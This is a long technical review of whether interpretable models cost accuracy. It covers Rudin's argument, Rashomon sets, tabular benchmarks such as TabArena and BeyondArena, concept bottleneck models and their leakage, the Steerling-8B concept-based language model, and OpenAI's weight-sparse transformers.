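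Noise narrows the gap between a better model and a worse one without closing it, so the theory does not support Rudin's stronger claim that complex neural networks have made no impact on noisy problems because they can't. On TabArena's classification tables, the tabular foundation model TabFM clearly outperforms a tuned neural network.

A large set of near-equal models does not require noisy labels either. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examined pools of neural networks that differed only in random elements of their training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, every network in the pool came within a small tolerance of the best. On harder datasets, the set grew more gradually as the tolerance increased. Because all these models were neural networks,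 their number does not show that a readable model would match them.

### Recidivism and credit

Rudin's case against black-box models relies largely on examples from two fields where outcomes are noisy and the input variables have clear meanings. The best-known example is a list of three rules that was as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County, although Rudin gives no accuracy percentages for either.

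COMPAS does not represent modern machine learning well. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret formula with more than 130 factors predicted no better than age, sex and prior offences. Other studies that Rudin cites support the general claim better. They found that standard and interpretable learning methods predicted recidivism about equally well for many types of crime.

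Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain data-entry errors, which are absent from a clean test set. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Rudin argues that these errors can make a complicated score less accurate in practice.

Boner and colleagues report that a decision tree needs between 5 and 10 leaves to reach black-box accuracy on four recidivism datasets, and 4 or 5 leaves on four credit datasets. Black-box accuracy is not high for recidivism. All the accuracies they plot for those datasets, with and without added noise, lie between roughly 55% and 75%.

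In the original debate in 2001, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

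These cases favour simple models because people had already turned the raw records into informative columns. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter version would forbid the black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

### Finding the model

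Even when a proof shows that a good simple model exists, finding one can be intractable in the worst case. Rudin warns that shortcuts such as CART may produce models with 200 conditions where five would be enough. When these models predict badly, it is unclear whether the search missed a good model or the model class doesn't contain one.

An optimal search removes that doubt. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule list, finds the list that minimizes training error plus a penalty of λ per rule, without trying every list. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best complete list so far scores 0.35. If the first five rules of another list already misclassify 31% of all cases, that list scores at least 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36. Further rules can't undo those mistakes, so the algorithm discards every list that begins with those five rules. With many such shortcuts and fast data structures, CORELS found the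 provably best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

Similar methods now find sparse trees within seconds or minutes, and one called TreeFARMS lists the entire Rashomon set of such trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) is about computing these sets more efficiently. In *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zhang (2026) extends optimal trees to numerical outcomes and survival times, and finds that sparse models can match or beat black boxes on such tasks.

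Optimal here means optimal on the training data for a given penalty, which does not guarantee the lowest expected loss on new data. A better search therefore does not always yield a better tree. Rudin mentions commercial software from 2017 that applied heavy optimisation to decision trees and, according to published reports, often did no better than CART.

### Correcting the data

In Rudin's New York power grid project, readable models helped people repair the data. The team wanted to predict manhole fires and explosions from records that included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data from the 1880s. The power company's engineers could discuss the logistic regression models, and their comments exposed faults in the dataset.

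This is a good reason to build a readable model at some stage of a project, but a weaker reason to use one as the final model, since a team could clean the data using a simple model and then train a complex one. Rudin says the most accurate predictors in the project were sparse models, though this is one team's experience and not a controlled comparison.

Explanation tools can sometimes reveal a model's problems too. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. An interpretable model would have revealed the problem, but Rudin grants that a black box with an explanation would have as well.

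### When good models disagree about a person

The abundance of good models has an uncomfortable side. Two models with the same error rate can err on different people. Semenova and colleagues give an upper bound on how often the predictions in a Rashomon set differ, averaged over pairs:

2(L̂ + θ)(1 − L̂ − θ) + 2θ

Here L̂ is the lowest training error. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the bound is 13% of cases if the best model errs on 5%, and 45% if it errs on 30%. When noise allows an accurate simple model to exist, the predictions of different models about who is a risk can also differ more.

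Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because experts can pick the tree that makes the most sense to them or add requirements without losing accuracy. But they can add only so much, as *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* finds that even a sparse model has difficulty meeting two criteria of trustworthiness at once.

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that a decision can be hard to justify when equally accurate models disagree about it. A rejected loan applicant may learn that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. If the bank uses a five-leaf tree, the applicant can at least read the rule behind the rejection, but the tree's accuracy does not explain why the bank chose it over the other model.

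## The measured gap on tabular data

In theory, the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models can be almost any size, so researchers have measured it on collections of real tabular datasets. The statistician David Hand found in an early study that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on datasets from the UCI repository. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites this result in advising analysts to start with simple models and measure the gain from each increase in complexity.

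Whether 90% of a complex model's predictive power is close to a tie depends on the unit. Suppose predictive power means the reduction in errors compared with always guessing the most common answer. If guessing errs on 40% of cases and the best complex model errs on 10%, a simple model with 90% of that power errs on 13%. It loses only a tenth of the improvement but makes 30% more mistakes than the complex model. People can cite the same three-percentage-point gap as evidence that the difference is trivial or that it is large.

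### Additive models against opaque ones

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings and used cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data in turn after training it on the rest. They did 68,500 runs, about 245 for each model on each dataset. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

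A strict trade-off would make readable models less accurate on every dataset, so a few datasets on which a GAM is as accurate as less readable models are enough to refute it. GAMs could still be noticeably less accurate on average. Refuting the strict trade-off does count against DARPA's chart, on which no model could be both accurate and readable. But someone deciding whether to use a GAM also needs to know how much accuracy they would usually lose.

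TabArena gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. Erickson and colleagues launched it with 51 tables, each randomly split into training and test data. Its interpretable models include the EBM and linear models (linear regression for quantities, logistic regression for classes). The main models to compare them with are LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost, three widely used programs for boosted trees.

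Besides Elo ratings, the leaderboard has a measure based on errors, which Erickson and colleagues call improvability. For a single table it is

(method's error − lowest error of any entry) / method's error

and the leaderboard shows the average over all tables. An improvability of 20% means that the best entry for each table has, on average, an error one fifth lower than the method's own. For tables with two classes, the error is 1 − AUC, where AUC is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Tables with more classes use log loss, which punishes confident wrong probabilities, and tables with numerical targets use the root of the average squared error.

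| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and averaged | Improvability, tuned and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 1317 | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

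"Averaged" means the software combined the predictions of copies of a model with different settings. Even RealMLP has an improvability of 6.4%, because no method is best on every table. TabPFNv2 cannot handle the larger tables, so Erickson and colleagues gave it the score of a default random forest on those.

LightGBM leads the EBM by 240 Elo points, so the EBM should win on about one table in five. That would be enough to refute a strict trade-off, but the EBM would still lose on most tables. The two are much closer in error. The EBM's improvability of 14.4% puts its error about 17% above that of the best entry, and the same conversion puts LightGBM's about 9% above it. The EBM's error is therefore about 7% larger than LightGBM's, though this is approximate because it treats an average of ratios as a single ratio. On a two-class table where LightGBM has an AUC of 0.85, an error 7% larger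 would mean an AUC of about 0.84.

The linear model's error is about 32% larger than LightGBM's. Replacing straight lines with curves and adding a few pairwise terms removes roughly three quarters of this gap. Since the EBM and LightGBM both add up small trees, most of the remaining 7% probably comes from interactions among three or more inputs, which the EBM leaves out. The two programs also train differently, so the 7% doesn't measure only the effect of leaving out those interactions.

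Some EBMs on the leaderboard are also hard to read. Three of the 51 tables have more than 1,000 columns, and nobody could study that many curves. Averaging several models can also make the result harder to read. When GAMs predict a quantity, their average is still a GAM, but it contains every pairwise term that any of them used. For classification, the average of their probabilities is generally not a sum of curves on the scale that the EBM uses. The tuned EBM without this extra averaging has an Elo rating of 1236 and an improvability of 15.0%, which puts its error about 8% above that of LightGBM with averaging. Limiting the number of curves would probably raise the error further.

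### Default settings and tuned ones

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM score almost the same. Their Elo ratings are 1202 and 1206, a difference well within the margin of error, and the EBM's error is only about 3% larger. Tuning and averaging raise LightGBM's rating by 326 points and the EBM's by 90. A more flexible method has more ways to overfit, so it would plausibly gain more from careful settings and averaging.

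The gap also depends on which opaque model is used for comparison. CatBoost reaches a rating of 1432 with its default settings, and its error is then about 8% below the EBM's. Two studies could therefore use the same tables without tuning any model, and one could report a tie between readable and opaque models while the other reported a clear loss for the readable ones.

The leaderboard slightly favours the EBM in one respect. Erickson and colleagues limited each training run to one hour, but the EBM software did not stop at the limit. They did not repeat the runs that went over because these were only a small fraction of the EBM's runs.

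### Readable models compared with one another

TabArena has no optimal sparse trees, rule lists or short equations, the models that Rudin's argument mostly relies on. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) covers some of these. The study tested nine readable methods on 137 tables with numerical targets and seven on 79 tables with two classes, all from a public collection called the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. It restricted the settings to keep the models small, for example by limiting decision trees to six levels. It included no opaque models, so its results rank the readable methods but don't show how they compare with boosted trees.

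For numerical targets, the ranking was clear. The EBM came first, followed by a group made up of symbolic regression, IGANN (a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks) and polynomial regression with a LASSO penalty, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful terms to zero. Linear models, single decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar stored cases, came last.

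The EBM's lead over symbolic regression was small. Billa and colleagues found no significant difference between the two when they compared the share of variance each method explained instead of their ranks. On many tabular datasets, then, the explicit equation from symbolic regression predicts about as well as the EBM's set of curves.

Symbolic regression did especially well on small tables but less well relative to other methods as the number of rows grew. Billa and colleagues first suspected that it had run out of time, but longer runs on a sample of tables did not improve its accuracy. The equations had stayed short even when there were enough data to support longer ones, so the researchers concluded that the software's rule for choosing among candidate equations probably penalises length too heavily. Given the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error, one would expect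 a preference for short equations to help on small tables and hurt on large ones.

On the two-class tables, the EBM scored slightly higher than the other methods and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the scores of the rest overlapped. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the differences between methods from characteristics such as a table's size, its number of columns and the overlap between its classes. Their predictions worked for numerical targets but mostly failed for classes. Noise in yes-or-no outcomes might explain why so many methods perform alike, as the Rashomon argument suggests, but the study did not test this.

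Whether the more readable of two readable models is also the less accurate depends on the pair. Nobody has a common scale for the readability of trees and equations, so Billa and colleagues compared sizes only within families:

- LASSO regression used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression and predicted about equally well.
- Polynomial regression was more accurate than either, but it had many more terms, including squares and products that are harder to interpret.
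- GOSDT, which searches for optimal sparse trees, produced much smaller trees than the standard algorithm and was only slightly less accurate.

Rudin suspected that Breiman's trees did badly because CART searched poorly. GOSDT's better search produced smaller trees on these tables, but not more accurate ones. However, GOSDT deliberately gives up some accuracy to make trees smaller, so a better search might still find a more accurate tree of the same size as the standard one.

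Efron's warning about the dull old standard also applies to comparisons between readable models. The researchers who introduced IGANN found that it could outperform the EBM, especially on small tables. Billa and colleagues usually found the reverse, and they point out that the earlier comparison had set the EBM's number of pairwise terms to zero.

### The cost in computing time

Billa and colleagues call longer training times an "interpretability tax". GOSDT took about 100 times as long as the standard tree algorithm. The more expressive methods, such as the EBM, IGANN and polynomial regression, needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as simpler ones. Symbolic regression ran for the full 300-second limit by design, because it can always examine more equations.

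Some of the extra time is due to flexibility rather than interpretability. An EBM, for example, is slower than a linear regression because it learns curves. GOSDT is a better example of interpretability adding time, since it returns the same kind of model as the standard algorithm and uses the extra time to find a smaller one. IGANN's times also reflect the test conditions, because every method ran on a single processor core without a graphics card, which puts neural networks at a disadvantage.

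Interpretable models are not consistently slower than opaque ones. In TabArena's results with default settings, the EBM typically trains in 4.7 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 2.0 for LightGBM and 6.8 for CatBoost. With full tuning, the figures are about 1,330 seconds for the EBM, 420 for LightGBM, 1,660 for CatBoost and 6,560 for RealMLP. The tuned and averaged EBM makes predictions about 13 times as fast as LightGBM.

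### Foundation models and small tables

The EBM had become nearly as accurate as boosted trees, but tabular foundation models have widened the gap between the EBM and the most accurate methods again. Three of these models, TabPFNv2, TabICL and TabDPT, were included in TabArena at launch. Together they had the lowest error on 29 of the 51 tables, compared with seven for boosted trees and two for the EBM. TabPFNv2's overall Elo rating of 1414 understates its performance because it was given random-forest scores on tables it could not handle. On the 33 tables within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, it was well ahead of the other methods.

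TabArena's maintainers keep updating the leaderboard, and newer models such as TabFM have reduced error further. In the launch results, RealMLP's error was about 9% below the EBM's. TabFM's error was 18% below RealMLP's in classification and 4% below it for numerical targets. Together, these figures put TabFM's error below the EBM's by roughly a quarter in classification and about 12% for numerical targets. Both estimates are rough because the two comparisons averaged errors differently and used different sets of tables. Even so, the classification gap is much larger than the 7% gap between the EBM and LightGBM.

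*Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark in which the TabArena team compared 11 models on 142 tables. Foundation models significantly outperformed all the others on half the tables, and at least one matched the best traditional model on another fifth. They did best on tables with up to 10,000 training rows and on those with random splits.

Foundation models have already learned from other tables, whereas an EBM learns each table from scratch. In practice, small tables therefore don't give a restricted model its best chance of competing on accuracy, although the earlier example with two inputs suggested they would.

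Foundation models also beat other opaque models, so most of this new gap is not caused by requiring a readable model. But an analyst who insists on a readable model still gives up that accuracy unless what the foundation model has learned can be transferred to the readable one.

One possible way is distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate the predictions of a complex one. GOSDT already uses a black box in a similar way. Billa and colleagues note that it speeds up its search for a good tree by using a reference ensemble, a set of opaque models trained on the same data. An analyst could fit a GAM to the probabilities that a foundation model predicts, rather than to the noisy labels. If those probabilities were good, the GAM's curves would need fewer labelled examples, so its estimation error would fall. Its approximation error would remain, because a sum of curves and pairwise terms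 cannot reproduce an interaction among five inputs. Distillation could therefore recover the part of the lead that comes from better use of limited data, but not the part that comes from relationships too complicated for a GAM to represent.

### Large, temporal and grouped tables

A random split suits only some applications. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people working with the same payment records. One wants to find fraud among past transactions and can test a model on a random sample of them. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and should use a temporal split, which tests the model only on transactions later than those in the training data. A grouped split keeps all the rows from one customer, hospital or country together, so the model has to predict for groups it has never seen. Random splits are often unsuitable. Erickson and colleagues excluded 68 otherwise suitable tables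 from TabArena because a random split would have been wrong for them.

In BeyondArena's overall results, foundation models trailed tuned traditional models on temporal, grouped and large tables, and on those with many columns. These categories overlap. Of the temporal tables, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. In an analysis of all the characteristics together, only having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split made a significant difference to the best foundation model's rank, while being temporal did not.

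The choice of split can also change which model looks best. The researchers replaced the grouped splits on two tables with random ones and compared the model rankings under each. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.49 and 0.60. With a random split, a model can score higher by recognising a particular hospital or customer, which doesn't help when the next case comes from a different one.

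The only interpretable model in BeyondArena is linear or logistic regression. Boosted trees and neural networks overtake foundation models on large and grouped tables, but because the benchmark doesn't include an EBM, its results don't show how much of the interpretable models' deficit disappears on those tables. An EBM might come close to boosted trees, as it does on TabArena, or it might fall further behind on tables with enough rows to reveal complicated interactions.

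In a harsher test of readable models, Billa and colleagues removed one quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data for numerical targets, such as the most expensive quarter of houses, and tested the models on those cases. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the three best methods. Polynomial regression and single trees dropped in the ranking. LASSO regression, which had been among the weaker methods on ordinary test data, held up better than they did.

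## The measured gap in image and language models

For images and text, researchers usually keep a neural network and try to make part of it interpretable, because a short rule about individual pixels would explain very little. Some make the network base its prediction on named concepts, while others remove most of its connections so that people can trace the rest.

Researchers can measure the gap between interpretable and ordinary networks in three ways. They can compare the networks' scores at equal compute, compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score, or compare the best interpretable model with the best model of any kind (the frontier). The size of the gap can look very different depending on the measure. Scores usually improve slowly with compute, so a network that scores only slightly lower at equal compute may need many times more to catch up.

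### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The part g turns an image x into scores for a list of named concepts, and the part f turns those scores into a prediction:

prediction = f(g(x))

The function f takes only the concept scores as input, not the image. If a radiologist notices that the model has scored a blemish on an X-ray as a bone spur, they can correct that score and f will update the prediction. This approach requires extra labelling, since somebody has to mark the concepts in every training image.

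Similar models existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them, which gave concept-based models a reputation for inaccuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether they were still less accurate when both kinds of model used modern networks. One task was to grade arthritis in about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The other was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

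They trained the bottleneck in three ways. The independent version trains f on the true concepts, and the sequential version trains it on the scores that g predicts. The joint version trains both parts together to minimise

prediction loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how closely the scores must match the human labels.

| Model | X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
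| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. These figures compare it with the ordinary network in the fourth row, which was trained without the concept labels and so lacked valuable information. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it was trained with the labels but did not have to base its predictions on them. Against that network, the joint bottleneck's lead on X-rays shrinks to within the margin of error, and its deficit on birds grows to 3.7 points.

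On the X-rays, the bottleneck models also needed far fewer training images to match the ordinary network, as expected if the concepts reduce estimation error without raising approximation error much.

### What the concepts leave out

The two tasks differ in how fully the concepts determine the answer. Radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the concepts leave out very little relevant information. The 112 bird attributes don't define a species. If photographs of two species have the same attributes, f must give both the same answer and will get at least one wrong. This is approximation error, which only a better list of concepts can reduce.

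*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well birds can be identified from their attributes alone, by training classifiers on the attributes that human annotators had ticked for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. Yet Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, which supposedly relied only on the attributes, identified 76% to 80%.

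Much of the discrepancy comes from the labels. Koh and colleagues found the individual annotations noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even in a photograph that shows only its head. Each species then has its own fixed set of attributes, so a network that recognises the species by any means can predict all of them from the species alone.

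Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' models matched the species-level labels about 97% of the time, which they could not have done by predicting only what was visible in each photograph.

The 37.5% is a reference point, and a model that looks at the image could legitimately do better, though probably not twice as well. A single crowd worker annotated each photograph, the workers sometimes made mistakes, and a yes-or-no label can't record that a wing is a slightly unusual brown.

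### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. Suppose a network gives one species of gull a "curved beak" score of 0.91 and another 0.94. A person reads both as "the beak is curved", but f can learn to tell the two species apart by the second decimal place.

Joint training encourages this leakage because it rewards any change to the scores that improves the final prediction. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01, so leakage may explain some of the joint model's advantage over the sequential one. Rounding every score to yes or no does not solve the problem when labels are assigned by species, since a pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify a species.

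Leakage also makes human corrections less reliable. Koh and colleagues found that correcting some of a model's concept mistakes could raise its accuracy well above that of an ordinary network. But if the "curved beak" score reflects the look of the whole bird, f learns to use it that way when predicting the species. When someone changes the score after inspecting the beak, f still uses the new score as information about the whole bird.

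Saralajew and colleagues traced the source of the extra information in the concept scores. They replaced a standard image network, which can use the whole photograph for every concept, with one that computes each concept score from a single small patch. They then froze the scores and trained a new classifier to name the species from them. The classifier was 72% accurate with the standard network's scores and 43% accurate with the patch-based scores. Some of the lost information may have been legitimate, because a small patch can't show a bird's size or overall shape.

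Even with the patches, the network often used the wrong evidence when it had species-level labels, predicting the colour of the wings, body or tail from the head.

The ordinary network in Koh and colleagues' experiment was right 82.5% of the time, so strictly enforcing the bottleneck might lower accuracy on these birds by around 40 percentage points instead of two to seven. This is a rough comparison across different networks, and poor annotations account for some of the drop. Still, it suggests that the small published gap depends heavily on leakage.

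### Variants that claim to remove the cost

Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector of numbers and pass these vectors to f, while people see one score per concept. These models recover much of the lost accuracy, partly because f can use information that the scores don't show. Saralajew and colleagues found that the scores alone could not reproduce the predictions, because the vectors held additional information about the species. When they covered the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept's score barely changed.

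Other variants do not use hand-labelled concepts. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how researchers came to use models such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase. With CLIP, a long list of concepts takes little more work than a short one, so the list can cover more of the relevant concepts. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still lists lower accuracy than the underlying network as a known problem of bottlenecks, and attributes it to the difficulty of learning rare concepts. Automatic labels also may not reflect the right evidence. Saralajew and colleagues cite a test in which concept scores of this kind kept 87% to 90% of their value after the researchers deleted the image region that showed the concept.

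Some researchers don't consider leakage a defect. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga has argued that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate, and Saralajew and colleagues agree. This is reasonable if the concept scores are only a useful extra, but harder to accept if a doctor or a court treats them as the reasons for a decision.

### Graphs of concepts

In a basic bottleneck, every concept feeds directly into the prediction. Dominici and colleagues developed a version that learns a graph of how the concepts depend on one another and predicts by following the graph's arrows. The graph shows which other concepts the model would update if someone changed one.

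*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes causal transparency, which means that people can understand how a model gets from one concept to the next, from causal reliability, which means that these steps match real causes. A model can be fully transparent even if its graph connects two concepts that are unrelated in reality.

Koh and colleagues give an example in which the difference affects accuracy. Suppose that swelling is a good sign of arthritis but does not cause it. A bottleneck model can use swelling as a concept, and correcting its swelling score will improve its predictions, even though reducing the swelling in a patient's knee would not cure the arthritis. A transparent graph can also use swelling, but a graph limited to causes of arthritis would have to leave it out.

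### Concept bottlenecks for text

Early bottlenecks for text were expensive to run. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024; ICLR 2025) describes an earlier method that used GPT-4 to label the concepts in each text and fed the labels to a linear classifier. Each text required several queries, so the method's developers tested it on only 250 texts. The paper's own method builds the concept layer into the language model, labels concepts without querying a large model, and can generate text as well as classify it.

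The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Like other diffusion language models, it fills in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. Before it scores the possible words, a concept module splits its internal state h into three parts:

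h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model's last step is linear, so each part adds a definite amount to the score of every possible word. An automatic pipeline produced the 33,732 named concepts from millions of documents, and the model learned another 101,196 that have no names. For each word, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, and the residual holds whatever they don't capture.

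The three parts always add up to h, so the module doesn't limit what the network can compute. Training penalties discourage the network from putting information in the residual but don't prevent it. This makes it less surprising that the module lowers accuracy only slightly. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual after testing a smaller model without it. Removing it lowered that model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending from four, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

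In the finished base model, concepts account for 88% of the contributions to the word scores, including concepts that have no names. Some named concepts are also unclear. When Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of 100 named concepts, 55% of the responses judged the words to form a recognisable concept.

### Language models with and without concepts

To measure the cost at equal compute, Madsen and colleagues trained the same networks with and without the concept module. They fitted curves in which the loss (the error in predicting text) is proportional to a power of the computation C:

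| Type of network | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | C^−0.060 | C^−0.070 |
| Diffusion | C^−0.053 | C^−0.072 |

They conclude that the module lowers performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale. The concept models' steeper curves suggest that the gap narrows as models grow. But Madsen and colleagues point out that the smallest concept models distort the curves, because the module makes up about 89% of the total when added to a network of 10 million parameters and only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

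The evidence also covers a narrower range of compute than the summary of the work implies. Madsen and colleagues write of three orders of magnitude, but the budgets in the comparison run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary networks, a 17-fold range, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for those with concepts, a 31-fold range. Training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets.

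A second set of curves gives another reason for caution. These curves estimate the loss each network would reach with unlimited data and parameters. For left-to-right networks, the estimate is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. But the ordinary network can compute everything the concept network can, so its best possible loss should be no higher. The estimates have wide margins of error, so they can't settle which network would do better with unlimited resources. A curve of the same kind, fitted only to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. That prediction covers only the model with concepts, so it doesn't measure the gap at that scale.

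At full size, the only comparison available is with other organisations' models. The first column below shows the average score on the seven tests that Madsen and colleagues used. The second leaves out the two mathematics tests.

| Model | All seven tests | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
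| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, each of which used between 2 and 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), compares the amounts of data. Steerling-8B used 1.35 trillion words and word fragments, and competing models used two to seven times as much.

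Steerling-8B beats DeepSeek 7B and Llama 2 7B overall only because of its scores on the two mathematics tests, a subject Guide Labs had emphasised late in training. It comes last on the other five tests. The gap is wider between the versions trained to follow instructions. On six tests that partly overlap with the first seven, Steerling-8B averages 33.6 and LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, averages 54.7.

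These results don't isolate the effect of readability on scores, because the models also differ in training data, methods and compute. Guide Labs also made at least one serious mistake in training. It hid too many of the words for much of the main training run, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before recovering in later training. Steerling-8B's results show that a model with a concept module can match weaker models of its size, but not how well the same model would have done without the module.

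### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code without choosing any concepts in advance. They forced most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of a network to another, to be zero.

After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and usually reduces the number it keeps during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

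To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of components that can do the task to a fixed standard while every other component is frozen at its average value. The size of this circuit is the number of connections among the remaining components, and a smaller circuit counts as more readable.

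The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects which kind it is. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then carries the kind of mark forward to where the quotation has to close. When the researchers disabled only the components in such circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

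On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. In a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. The trade-off therefore weakens as the networks get larger, at least among these small models.

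Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of similar ability, both to train and to run. The main obstacle is that graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered weights don't form such blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, though better training methods could reduce the compute needed.

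A hundredfold difference in compute can correspond to a moderate gap in score. If the loss falls as C^−0.060, as in Madsen and colleagues' ordinary left-to-right networks, a model with a hundredth of the compute has a loss about 32% higher, and one with a thousandth about 51% higher. These figures are rough, because those networks were trained on web text and the calculation extrapolates beyond the fitted range.

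The extra compute sometimes yields real understanding. One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

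But small circuits are not always easy to read. Gao and colleagues closely examined three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would have been hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

### Evidence at frontier scale

| Comparison | Measure of cost | Result | Largest scale tested |
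|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, same network with and without a bottleneck | Score at roughly equal compute | No loss on X-rays, 2 to 7 points on birds | Standard image networks |
| Madsen and colleagues, same network with and without concepts | Loss at equal compute | Small offset, according to fitted curves | About 3 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B and other models | Score at unequal compute | About 11% lower with 2 to 16 times less compute | 8 billion parameters |
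| Gao and colleagues, sparse and ordinary models | Compute at equal score | 100 to 1,000 times more | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |

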